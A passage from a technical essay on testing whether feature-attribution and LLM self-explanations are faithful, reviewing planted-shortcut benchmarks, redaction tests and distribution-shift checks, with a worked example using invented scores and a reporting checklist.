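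They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five alterations (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark). About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful explanation of those networks should place nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP came closest. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with the 40% expected from random attributions.

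Attention weights did worse in a similar test on beer reviews. The labels were random, and the only clue to a review's label was whether its articles had all become "the" or all become "a". The model was over 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

Even with planted features, the evaluator has to choose a reference before judging a check right or wrong. A clean photograph is a natural input in the watermark dataset, but it isn't neutral, because only negative images lack the watermark. Replacing the watermark in a positive image with the original pixels should therefore take the score from near 1 to near 0. Fair natural fills would contain the watermark half the time, so the mean score would be about 0.5. The information component is therefore about 1 if the reference is the clean photograph and about 0.5 if it is the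 mean over fair fills.

When r is above 0.5, a model can rely partly on the altered region, which is closer to how natural models behave. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a perfect classifier, the altered region's share of the Shapley value for accuracy is at least 1.5 − r, or 80% at r = 0.7. As r rose, SHAP's attributions to the altered region fell for watermarks, as they should, but not for the other alterations.

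In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserted invented tokens, and labeled the copies by those tokens alone. The copies made the training sets 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token decides the label. In another, the token counts only if a second one is also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decides the label.

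Tests confirmed that the models trained with the extra texts relied on the shortcut. They were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing it, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. Training with the extra texts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models still worked as normal classifiers.

This is good ground truth for attributions, but it needs care when testing score drops. About half of the planted reviews already have a sentiment that matches the planted label. Erasing the shortcut from one of these leaves words that support the same answer, so the score may hardly change. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label. That version is better for erasure tests, and its attribution results were very similar.

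### Removing parts that the model has seen missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid grey patches by drawing their own birds. Each of 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they render the scene again without one. They also remove random parts from half of the training images, so birds without beaks are part of the training distribution. For these images, they count every species that fits the remaining parts as equally correct.

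The parts are highly redundant. They allow 2,592 combinations for only 50 species, so if the species are a random draw, removing one part leaves four that still identify the bird about 92% of the time on average. In those cases, a perfect classifier's probability shouldn't fall, whichever part it normally relies on. Hesse and colleagues instead measure a part's importance by the fall in the raw class score, which can change when the probability doesn't. Their "ground truth" is therefore itself the result of an erasure test, though one whose replacement is familiar to the model.

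Explainers ranked the five parts rather poorly by this standard. The average rank correlation, converted from the published scores, ranged from −0.52 for a prototype-based network to 0.58 for RISE on a vision transformer.

The scenes also contain background objects, which provide features the models don't use. For all but one of the 24 combinations of model and explainer, removing a background object left the class score within 5% of its original value at least 99% of the time. FunnyBirds therefore includes both used and unused features, but all of its removals are familiar. An evaluator could add an unfamiliar removal by painting the same beak grey.

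*AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic data and synthetic networks, which guarantees that the true attribution is known. The paper acknowledges that this setting may look primitive compared with real data and networks.

### Testing metrics without knowing the answer

Most studies of faithfulness metrics have no such models, so they test something weaker, such as consistency. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing. They treat each image as an examiner who ranks the explainers, and measure agreement between the examiners with Krippendorff's alpha:

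α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Identical rankings on every image give 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The study compared four explainers and an edge detector on one CIFAR-10 network. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, for AOPC with the 100 most important pixels erased and replaced with the average colour. Replacing them with random colours instead lowered alpha to 0.22. The edge detector ignores the network and was easy to rank, and leaving it out lowered the two figures to 0.37 and 0.13.

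The overall rankings also reversed with the order of erasure. When erased pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input ranked best if the most important pixels were erased first and worst if the least important were. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least important pixels were erased first. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it gives low scores to flat areas of colour, where painting in the average removes little that helps classification. Painting along an edge changes the edge's contrast without removing the edge.

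Neither low nor high agreement proves whether a metric is valid. If one explainer really is more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image, so agreement would be low. If compact grey regions disrupt a network's predictions, a deletion test might favour the explainer that selects them on every image, and alpha would be high because of distribution shift.

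Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same statistic to metrics that do not use erasure. They joined four photographs into a mosaic and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the two from the target class. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 across ImageNet, but it stayed below 0.6 for a VGG-11.

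These figures are much better than Tomsett's, but the mosaics still involve distribution shift. Although the photographs came from the training data, the networks had learned from single pictures, not grids of four. The metric also assumes that the evidence for "cat" lies in the cat pictures. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails for similar classes, and that an explainer could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel.

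Instability across replacements is also hard to interpret without ground truth. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. It reports that the best method depends on the replacement even for linear models. For example, if f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (4, 2), replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 4 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Replacing it with an average, say 1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, lowers the output by 3 and 1.5, so the order reverses. This happens because the two tests use different references, not because the linear model behaves strangely on unfamiliar inputs.

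Diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric prefers a real explanation to a random one, comes closer to a test of correctness. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* estimated it from 8,000 pairs of explanations for each model and dataset:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
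| Share of tokens erased before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether erasing the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The poor result in the last row mostly reflects ties. Erasing one token rarely changes the predicted class, so the metric usually gives both explanations the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a preference.

The method assumes that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than a random one. If this is false for a share ε of pairs, the estimate can be off by up to ε. The choice of real explanations is a bigger concern for diagnosing score drops, because two of the six explainer settings, LIME and word omission, also work by removing words. Word omission rates a word by the score drop when it is deleted, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures, so the two can agree even when shift causes the entire drop. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020),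 explainers that handled removed features the same way as the test also had an advantage on handwritten digits, whether the test replaced those features with zeros or used a surrogate model.

Later work has changed both the metrics and the pairs. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) weakens tokens in proportion to their attributions instead of removing them entirely, and reports that this raised the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to natural-language explanations. Editing the model is a step towards known reliance, because the researcher has deliberately changed what the answer depends on.

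### A two-by-two test

To test a check on score drops, the researcher has to vary separately whether the model relies on the erased feature and whether its training data included the replacement. One text classifier can cover all four combinations.

The researcher plants two invented words in some of the training reviews. The signal word determines the label, and the decoy appears equally often with both labels. The decoy has to appear in reviews both with and without the signal word, or its presence would indicate whether the signal word is there. The researcher also replaces random words during training with a token called the familiar token. Another token, the new token, is in the vocabulary but never appears during training.

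Before running any check, the researcher replaces the decoy with ordinary words to confirm that the score doesn't change, because a feature that is uninformative about the label can still affect the model, as in Hooker's artificial dataset. The test reviews should be lukewarm, so that the score can fall further after the signal is removed.

Suppose the classifier scores a review containing both words at 0.95. With ordinary words in place of the signal, the mean is 0.55, and with ordinary words in place of the decoy it is still 0.95. If the new token lowers any score by 0.30 through shift, the drops are:

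| | Familiar token | New token |
|---|---|---|
| Signal erased | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Decoy erased | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The drop of 0.30 for the decoy is the false alarm that a good check should catch. If the classifier ignores the new token, this drop is zero, the two columns are the same, and the experiment can't test anything about shift. The researcher should therefore confirm that the new token lowers the score.

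The next table gives the expected result of each check. These results are derived from how the checks work and the invented numbers above, not measured. They assume that ordinary words carry little evidence, that the signal has no duplicate, and that the new token does the same damage wherever it appears. The last column lists the cells that a check can fail to distinguish, including cases where those assumptions fail.

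| Check | Signal, familiar | Signal, new | Decoy, familiar | Decoy, new | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over random removal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Decoy with signal, if erasing the decoy causes extra shift |
| Deletion drop and insertion gain | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.30 | Decoy with signal under the new token |
| Drop with ordinary words instead | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Signal with decoy, if the signal has a duplicate |
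| Likelihood under a model of natural text | Unusual | Unusual | Unusual | Unusual | All four |
| Discriminator | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | All four |
| Activations, compared with training-like inputs | Typical | Unusual | Typical | Unusual | Signal with decoy |
| Copies with different seeds | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Signal with decoy |
| Drop after adapting to the new token | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Signal with decoy, if reliance moves |

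Likelihood and the discriminator each give the same result in every cell because a masked review looks unnatural regardless of which word is missing or what the classifier learned. Training the language model on texts with the familiar token would let it separate the columns, but not the rows.

The activation and seed checks do distinguish the columns, at least when the new token disturbs the model in a way they can detect. They show whether a drop may include distribution shift, but not whether the model used the erased word, so they give the same result for the signal and the decoy.

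If the damage from the new token is additive, deletion and insertion agree in all four cells, and the decoy appears to matter on both curves. If the score instead collapses at the first new token and stays low, deletion shows a large drop and insertion shows no gain for both the signal and the decoy.

Random removal, ordinary fills and adaptation can separate the signal from the decoy, so they are worth testing on harder versions. For random removal, the researcher can choose a decoy that the tokenizer splits into five pieces, so that erasing it leaves five new tokens in a row. For ordinary fills and adaptation, the researcher can add a second signal word that duplicates the first. The two-token shortcut from Bastings and colleagues is useful for testing deletion and insertion because it makes the classifier compute an AND.

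With enough models, the experiment yields the probabilities needed to weigh a check's result. Suppose the researcher trains 100 classifiers and tests each with the new token, and a check indicates reliance in 90 of them for the signal and in 30 for the decoy. The likelihood ratio is 3, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 4.1. The classifier is the right unit to count because thousands of reviews run through one classifier are all affected by how it responds to the new token.

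The studies above have measured parts of this grid. Hesse and colleagues' birds cover the familiar column. The closest thing to a comparison between columns comes from Bastings and colleagues, who ran LIME on BERT with two different tokens in place of hidden words. Fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. They measured precision, the share of LIME's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut:

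| Data | Shortcut | Unknown-word token | Mask token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | One token | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SST-2 | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | One token | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Toxic comments | One token | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.58 |
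| Toxic comments | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because the model had seen it during fine-tuning. That is plausible, but more than half of the total difference comes from one row, and each result comes from a single training run. The experiment also tests how well an explainer finds the signal, and it includes no decoy, so it can't measure how often a check raises a false alarm.

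### From planted features to natural ones

Results don't always carry over, even from one planted feature to another. Gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time in LSTMs, an older kind of text network, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB. On BERT, its precision never exceeded 0.59. The size of the gradient worked better on BERT, where its precision was 0.87 or more, than on LSTMs, where it was only about 0.5 on most tests. Tomsett and colleagues had also tried images with known explanations, but they could only use very simple models, and the results didn't match what they later saw with more complex ones.

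Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic. Using real backgrounds and textured parts barely changed their analysis, and they think their findings carry over to real data because several agree with earlier studies. That agreement is weak support where the earlier studies used the deletion tests in question. Hesse and colleagues also recommend running benchmarks on natural images alongside their own.

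Checks that use ordinary fills or adaptation probably look more reliable on planted words than they would on natural ones. An invented token has no synonyms, and nothing else in the review predicts it, so a language model won't put it back and an adapted classifier can't easily switch to a substitute. Both are more likely with a real word like "superb", which usually appears with other praise. The researcher can make the test more realistic by planting partial duplicates, letting the signal be wrong some of the time, and using existing words.

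Estimates of shift may carry over somewhat better, because the mask token is the same whether it covers an invented word or a natural one. They still depend on how many masks appear and where, so the planted words should match the explainer's selections in length and position.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their explainers on models trained to be certain to use known features before turning to the real model. Checks on score drops are worth testing the same way, ideally with the evaluator's own architecture, data and replacement scheme. A check that can't distinguish a signal from a decoy under these easy conditions is unlikely to do better on natural words, and even if it passes, it may still fail when the evidence is redundant.

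## A worked diagnosis of a language model's explanation

Suppose an instruction-tuned language model, meaning one trained to follow written requests, has to classify this film review:

> We went in expecting very little. The script is witty, the two leads are magnetic together, and the last scene left me grinning. The sound mix is muddy in places, but I barely noticed.

The model gives the review a 0.94 probability of being positive. When the evaluator asks which words decided the answer, it lists "witty", "magnetic" and "grinning". The evaluator replaces each word with "[REDACTED]", and the probability falls to 0.38. The review and scores are invented.

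A list like this is a self-explanation. The model generates it as ordinary text, possibly without calculating importance at all. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they had arrived at their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but some of its answers described the numbers as placeholders.

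### The redaction test

The evaluator is following the procedure in Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They ask a chat model to classify a text, then to list the words needed to determine the answer. They replace those words with the marker and ask the model to classify the redacted text in a new session, where it can't see its earlier answer. The classification prompt is the same both times. For reviews, it warns that the text can contain redacted words, and it allows "neutral" and "unknown" as answers. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

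The tests covered five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. The results depended on both the model and the task. Word lists from the largest Llama 2 model were not faithful on film reviews, but they were faithful on sentence pairs and on bAbI-1, whose artificial questions each depend on about two words. Mistral 7B was much better than the others at listing sentiment words. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the Llama 2 results.

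Madsen and colleagues also argue that the marker causes no distribution shift. They note that removing the redaction warning from the prompt hardly changed accuracy, but they measured this on intact texts, so it shows only that the warning is harmless there. They also had the models write the redacted texts themselves and got similar results. They reason that text a model has written must be in-distribution for it. However, both versions of the redacted texts contain the same marker, so the results would also be similar if the marker disrupted a model's predictions.

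The marker is less likely to have caused the failures. If it made Llama 2 answer "unknown" regardless of which words it replaced, the explanations would have looked faithful, and on film reviews they mostly didn't. But a long review contains many sentiment words, so a short list of words that the model really used can still fail this test.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) limited each explanation to one word, because redacting more words is more likely to change the prediction. On 1,000 posts from the Sentiment140 dataset, redacting the word that a 7-billion-parameter model named changed its prediction 12.4% of the time. Redacting the most damaging word in each post, which they found by trying every word, changed the prediction 34.2% of the time. Because there are only two possible labels,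 this is the maximum for any single word, and the model's choices achieved about a third of it. We would need the figure for a random word to know whether 12.4% is better than chance.

They then trained the model to name those most damaging words, and on new posts the rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. The training words were those that lowered the score most when replaced with the same marker used in the test, so the model may partly have learned which redactions disrupt its output. That can't fully explain the gain, because training in one style of explanation also improved the others. One of those styles asks the model to rewrite the text so that its answer changes, and uses no marker.

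### What is particular to generative models

Deleting the three words would leave "The script is, the two leads are together, and the last scene left me." That sentence is ungrammatical and contains two claims the reviewer never made.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such texts are to models that generate text one token at a time. They counted an altered film-review sentence as off-distribution if its likelihood was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the share depended on which attribution method chose the words:

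| Replacement | Share off-distribution |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Words from a fine-tuned language model | 1–11% |

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the classification task, no replacement exceeded 2.3%. Evaluators therefore have more reason to worry about shift when they prompt a general-purpose model than when they use a fine-tuned classifier, although low likelihood doesn't prove that the classification suffered.

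An instruction-tuned model may also treat the marker as part of the message. "REDACTED" appears in legal documents and in place of offensive language, so it could suggest that the missing word was rude. It could also serve as an instruction not to guess, especially in a prompt that mentions redaction and offers "unknown" as an answer. The evaluator can test this by changing the marker or the warning while covering the same words.

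The number of markers is another choice. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in generated text, uses one marker for each token of the hidden phrase so that every later word keeps the same position in both runs. But this puts several markers in a row whenever the tokenizer splits a word.

A model can give different answers on different runs even when the input is unaltered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests for ignoring this variation and notes that removing a comma can change a model's output. Both effects are easy to measure before any erasure.

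### Model A: mostly lost information

Before starting, the evaluator decides how to judge the claim that most of the 0.56 drop comes from losing the three words. For the claim to hold, the information component must be above 0.28. As a stopping rule, the evaluator will run another check only if one of its possible results would change the verdict.

Removing a comma from the review changes model A's score by 0.01, so a drop of 0.56 is far outside the noise.

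For matched random removal, the evaluator redacts three other content words with the same marker, and repeats this 200 times with different random draws. The mean drop is 0.08, and no draw reaches the 0.56 drop from redacting the explanation's words, so three markers alone have little effect on this model's score. This is enough to show that the explanation beats chance. But some of the excess of 0.48 could still come from distribution shift, because a marker in place of "witty" might suggest a censored insult, unlike one in place of "scene".

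**Other replacements.** A separate language model fills the three gaps 100 times without being told the review's sentiment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fill models aim for the opposite label, which suits their test but would add contrary evidence here. Model A's mean score over the filled versions is 0.52, a drop of 0.42 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.48). Filling the gaps with words of the same class from other reviews gives a drop of 0.45. Both drops are well above 0.28, and the first leaves only 0.14 of the erasure drop for distribution shift to explain, so the evaluator can stop here for a routine report.

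If the stakes are higher, the next step is to check the perplexity of the filled-in reviews, because the split depends on them. The redacted review has a higher perplexity than 99% of held-out reviews, which is expected and doesn't change the diagnosis. Reviews filled in by the fill model are typically at the 54th percentile. Those filled in with words from other reviews are typically at the 91st, so the 0.45 drop measured with them may be partly due to distribution shift.

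The evaluator collects 2,000 other reviews, fills three random gaps in each, and trains a discriminator to tell the filled reviews from natural ones. It reaches 57% accuracy on held-out reviews. "Charming" and "engaging" are far too common among the fills it flags most confidently. The fill model evidently produces too much praise, so the estimated information component is too low. Reweighting the fills raises the estimate from 0.42 to 0.44.

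Model A's weights are available, so the evaluator adapts a copy by fine-tuning it with the same prompt and with markers over random words in half the examples of each batch. Mixing in some of the model's original instruction data, as Doi and colleagues did, helps the copy keep its other abilities. The evaluator then redacts the same three words as before, without asking the copy for a new list. The score drops by 0.43 for this copy and by 0.55 for a copy given the same amount of training without markers. This result agrees with the estimate from the fills.

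We conclude that model A relied on the words it named. We report that reliance as about 0.42, alongside the raw score drop of 0.56.

### Models B and C: the same drop, other verdicts

Two more models give the same review the same scores before and after redaction and name the same three words. Model C is closed, meaning its developer offers access only through a service and doesn't release the weights.

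| Drop in score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named words, redaction marker | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random words, redaction marker | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Named words, three dots in brackets | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Named words, a blank line to fill in | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Named words, language-model fills | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| The same fills, reweighted | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
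| Named words, words from other reviews | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Named words, marker, after adaptation | 0.43 | 0.10 | Not possible |

For model B, random removal already casts doubt on the explanation. Redacting three random content words lowers the score by 0.41 on average, and 22 of the 200 draws lower it by at least 0.56. An evaluator who needed to show that the explanation beats chance could stop here and report that the evidence doesn't show this.

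Changing the marker then takes two extra runs of the model and identifies a cause. The same words are missing each time, but the drop ranges from 0.16 to 0.56, so the shift component differs by up to 0.40 between markers. Filling the gaps with ordinary words lowers the score by only about 0.1, whichever source the words come from. Most of the drop therefore comes from distribution shift, and the evaluator can stop without training anything.

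This verdict concerns only the drop and doesn't prove that model B ignores "witty", because the rest of the review is also favourable and may keep the score high by itself. To test that, the evaluator could replace "but I barely noticed" with something neutral and repeat the fills.

Model C is harder to diagnose. Its service returns only a label, so the evaluator has to run each version of the review 100 times and count how often the answer is "positive". Random removal leaves an excess of 0.32, which is encouraging but could come from either lost information or distribution shift. The three markers give similar drops, but they may all share the same shift. The estimated information component is 0.16 with language-model fills (interval about 0.07 to 0.25) and 0.40 with words from other reviews (about 0.29 to 0.51). The threshold of 0.28 lies between the two intervals.

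The checks on the fills matter for this model, but they don't settle the question. The fill model leans towards praise, so its estimate of 0.16 is probably too low, and reweighting raises it only to 0.22. Filling with words from other reviews makes unusual texts, so that estimate, 0.40, may be too high. It also corresponds to the marginal reference, not the conditional one. A second fill model gives 0.31. More runs would narrow each interval but wouldn't make the estimates agree. An adapted copy could help, but nobody outside the company can train one.

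The evaluator should stop here and report all the estimates. Trying more replacements until one gives a clear answer would amount to choosing the answer. Every estimate is above zero, which supports the weaker claim that the words mattered to some extent, but it is still unclear whether the words account for most of the drop.

### Holding the amount of text constant

An evaluator might next ask whether an attribution method would have found better words than the ones the model named. This comparison is fair only if both explanations erase the same amount. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show how badly the comparison can go wrong when the amounts differ for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time (Llama and Mistral are examples).

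The diagnosis starts from a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, between 0 and 1, and sets the internal vectors of the other words to zero. It then measures how far the model's output distribution moves. An explainer that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so the output stays closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most attribution methods kept about 20 or fewer. As expected, random scores came second out of eight on the test of whether the kept words are sufficient.

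Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average survival probability over the m words equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π.

Suppose one explainer gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The first keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. With π = 0.45, the first needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and produces the second set. The two explanations then get the same result, as they should, because they differed only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

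With this control, random scores had the lowest average on the sufficiency test for both models. When the test removed the important words instead, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on Llama. With Mistral on a set of film-review sentences, they beat all eight. Huang and Chan note that the methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

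Grad-ELLM, the paper's own attribution method, had the best average on the removal test, at 0.919 on Llama against 0.779 for random scores. Most of that lead comes from BoolQ. Without that dataset, its average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention. The metric divides the change in the output by the change when every word is zeroed, and on BoolQ even random scores gave 1.89. Partly erasing a passage therefore changed the output more than blanking it entirely, which lost evidence alone doesn't easily explain. The damaged input itself may be changing the output, or the model's answer to a blank input may happen to be close to its original answer.

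The correction controls how much text remains on average, but not which words remain or how zeroed vectors affect the model. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text. For a self-explanation, the equivalent control is to fix the number of words.

### Closed models and recent results

Zeroing vectors, gradients, activation checks and adaptation all require access to the model's internals. With a closed model, the evaluator can run only the checks that alter the text. Running the other checks on an open model instead would reveal little about the closed one, because models A and B responded so differently to the same marker.

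Even the score is harder to obtain. With 100 runs for each version of the review, model C's drop of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.054, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 730 runs each. Asking the model to state its confidence is no substitute. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of ChatGPT that tried this and found the stated scores poorly calibrated. It was also hard to get the model to classify texts with missing information. Madsen and colleagues left closed models out of their own study because providers change them without notice, which prevents replication, and because the licences could have made the researchers liable for damaging results.

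Teofili and colleagues used two current closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5, and the open Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the features, most important first, and measured the area under the F1 curve, where a lower value indicates a better explanation. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while attribution methods designed for this task stayed below 0.1. The results varied by less than 5% over five repetitions.

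This is good evidence that self-explanations do worse on the removal test, but the test favours the attribution methods in two ways. These methods find important features by altering the records and measuring how the answer changes, much as the test does. Also, if F1 counts correct matches, as is usual for this task, a model that answers "no match" to any damaged record scores zero regardless of which evidence was removed. The study compares the explainers only with each other and not with a random-removal baseline, which would have shown how much of the drop is due to that default answer.

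*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion using a different test, which measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions. The test doesn't depend on a redaction marker, so it avoids this source of distribution shift. However, an explanation can help with prediction without naming the words that decided a particular answer.

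### What to report beside a drop

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, on the principle that an attribution means little without the assumptions behind it. A score drop needs its own list:

- the claim under test, the threshold for accepting it, and the reference for missing words, all fixed before the checks;
- the model's version, the dates of the runs and the full prompts, including any warning about redaction and any "unknown" option;
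- how the score was obtained (label probabilities or repeated runs), with the number of runs and of refusals;
- the erased words, their number, and the rule for words that occur twice or not at all;
- the exact marker, the number of markers per word, and the drop with at least one other marker;
- the change in score when the same input runs again or loses a comma;
- the random-removal baseline, its spread, and what the random words had in common with the chosen ones;
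- the score when every word is redacted, which reveals the model's default answer;
- the drops under at least two unlike replacements, with some of the filled texts for readers to judge;
- the perplexity of those fills and a discriminator's accuracy on them, if the verdict depends on them;
- separate results for correct and incorrect predictions, since Claude's self-explanations did much worse on incorrect ones in two of Teofili and colleagues' three prompting set-ups;
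- the drop after adaptation, or a statement that the model's weights were unavailable;
- the estimated information and shift components with their intervals, and the verdict, including "undecided".
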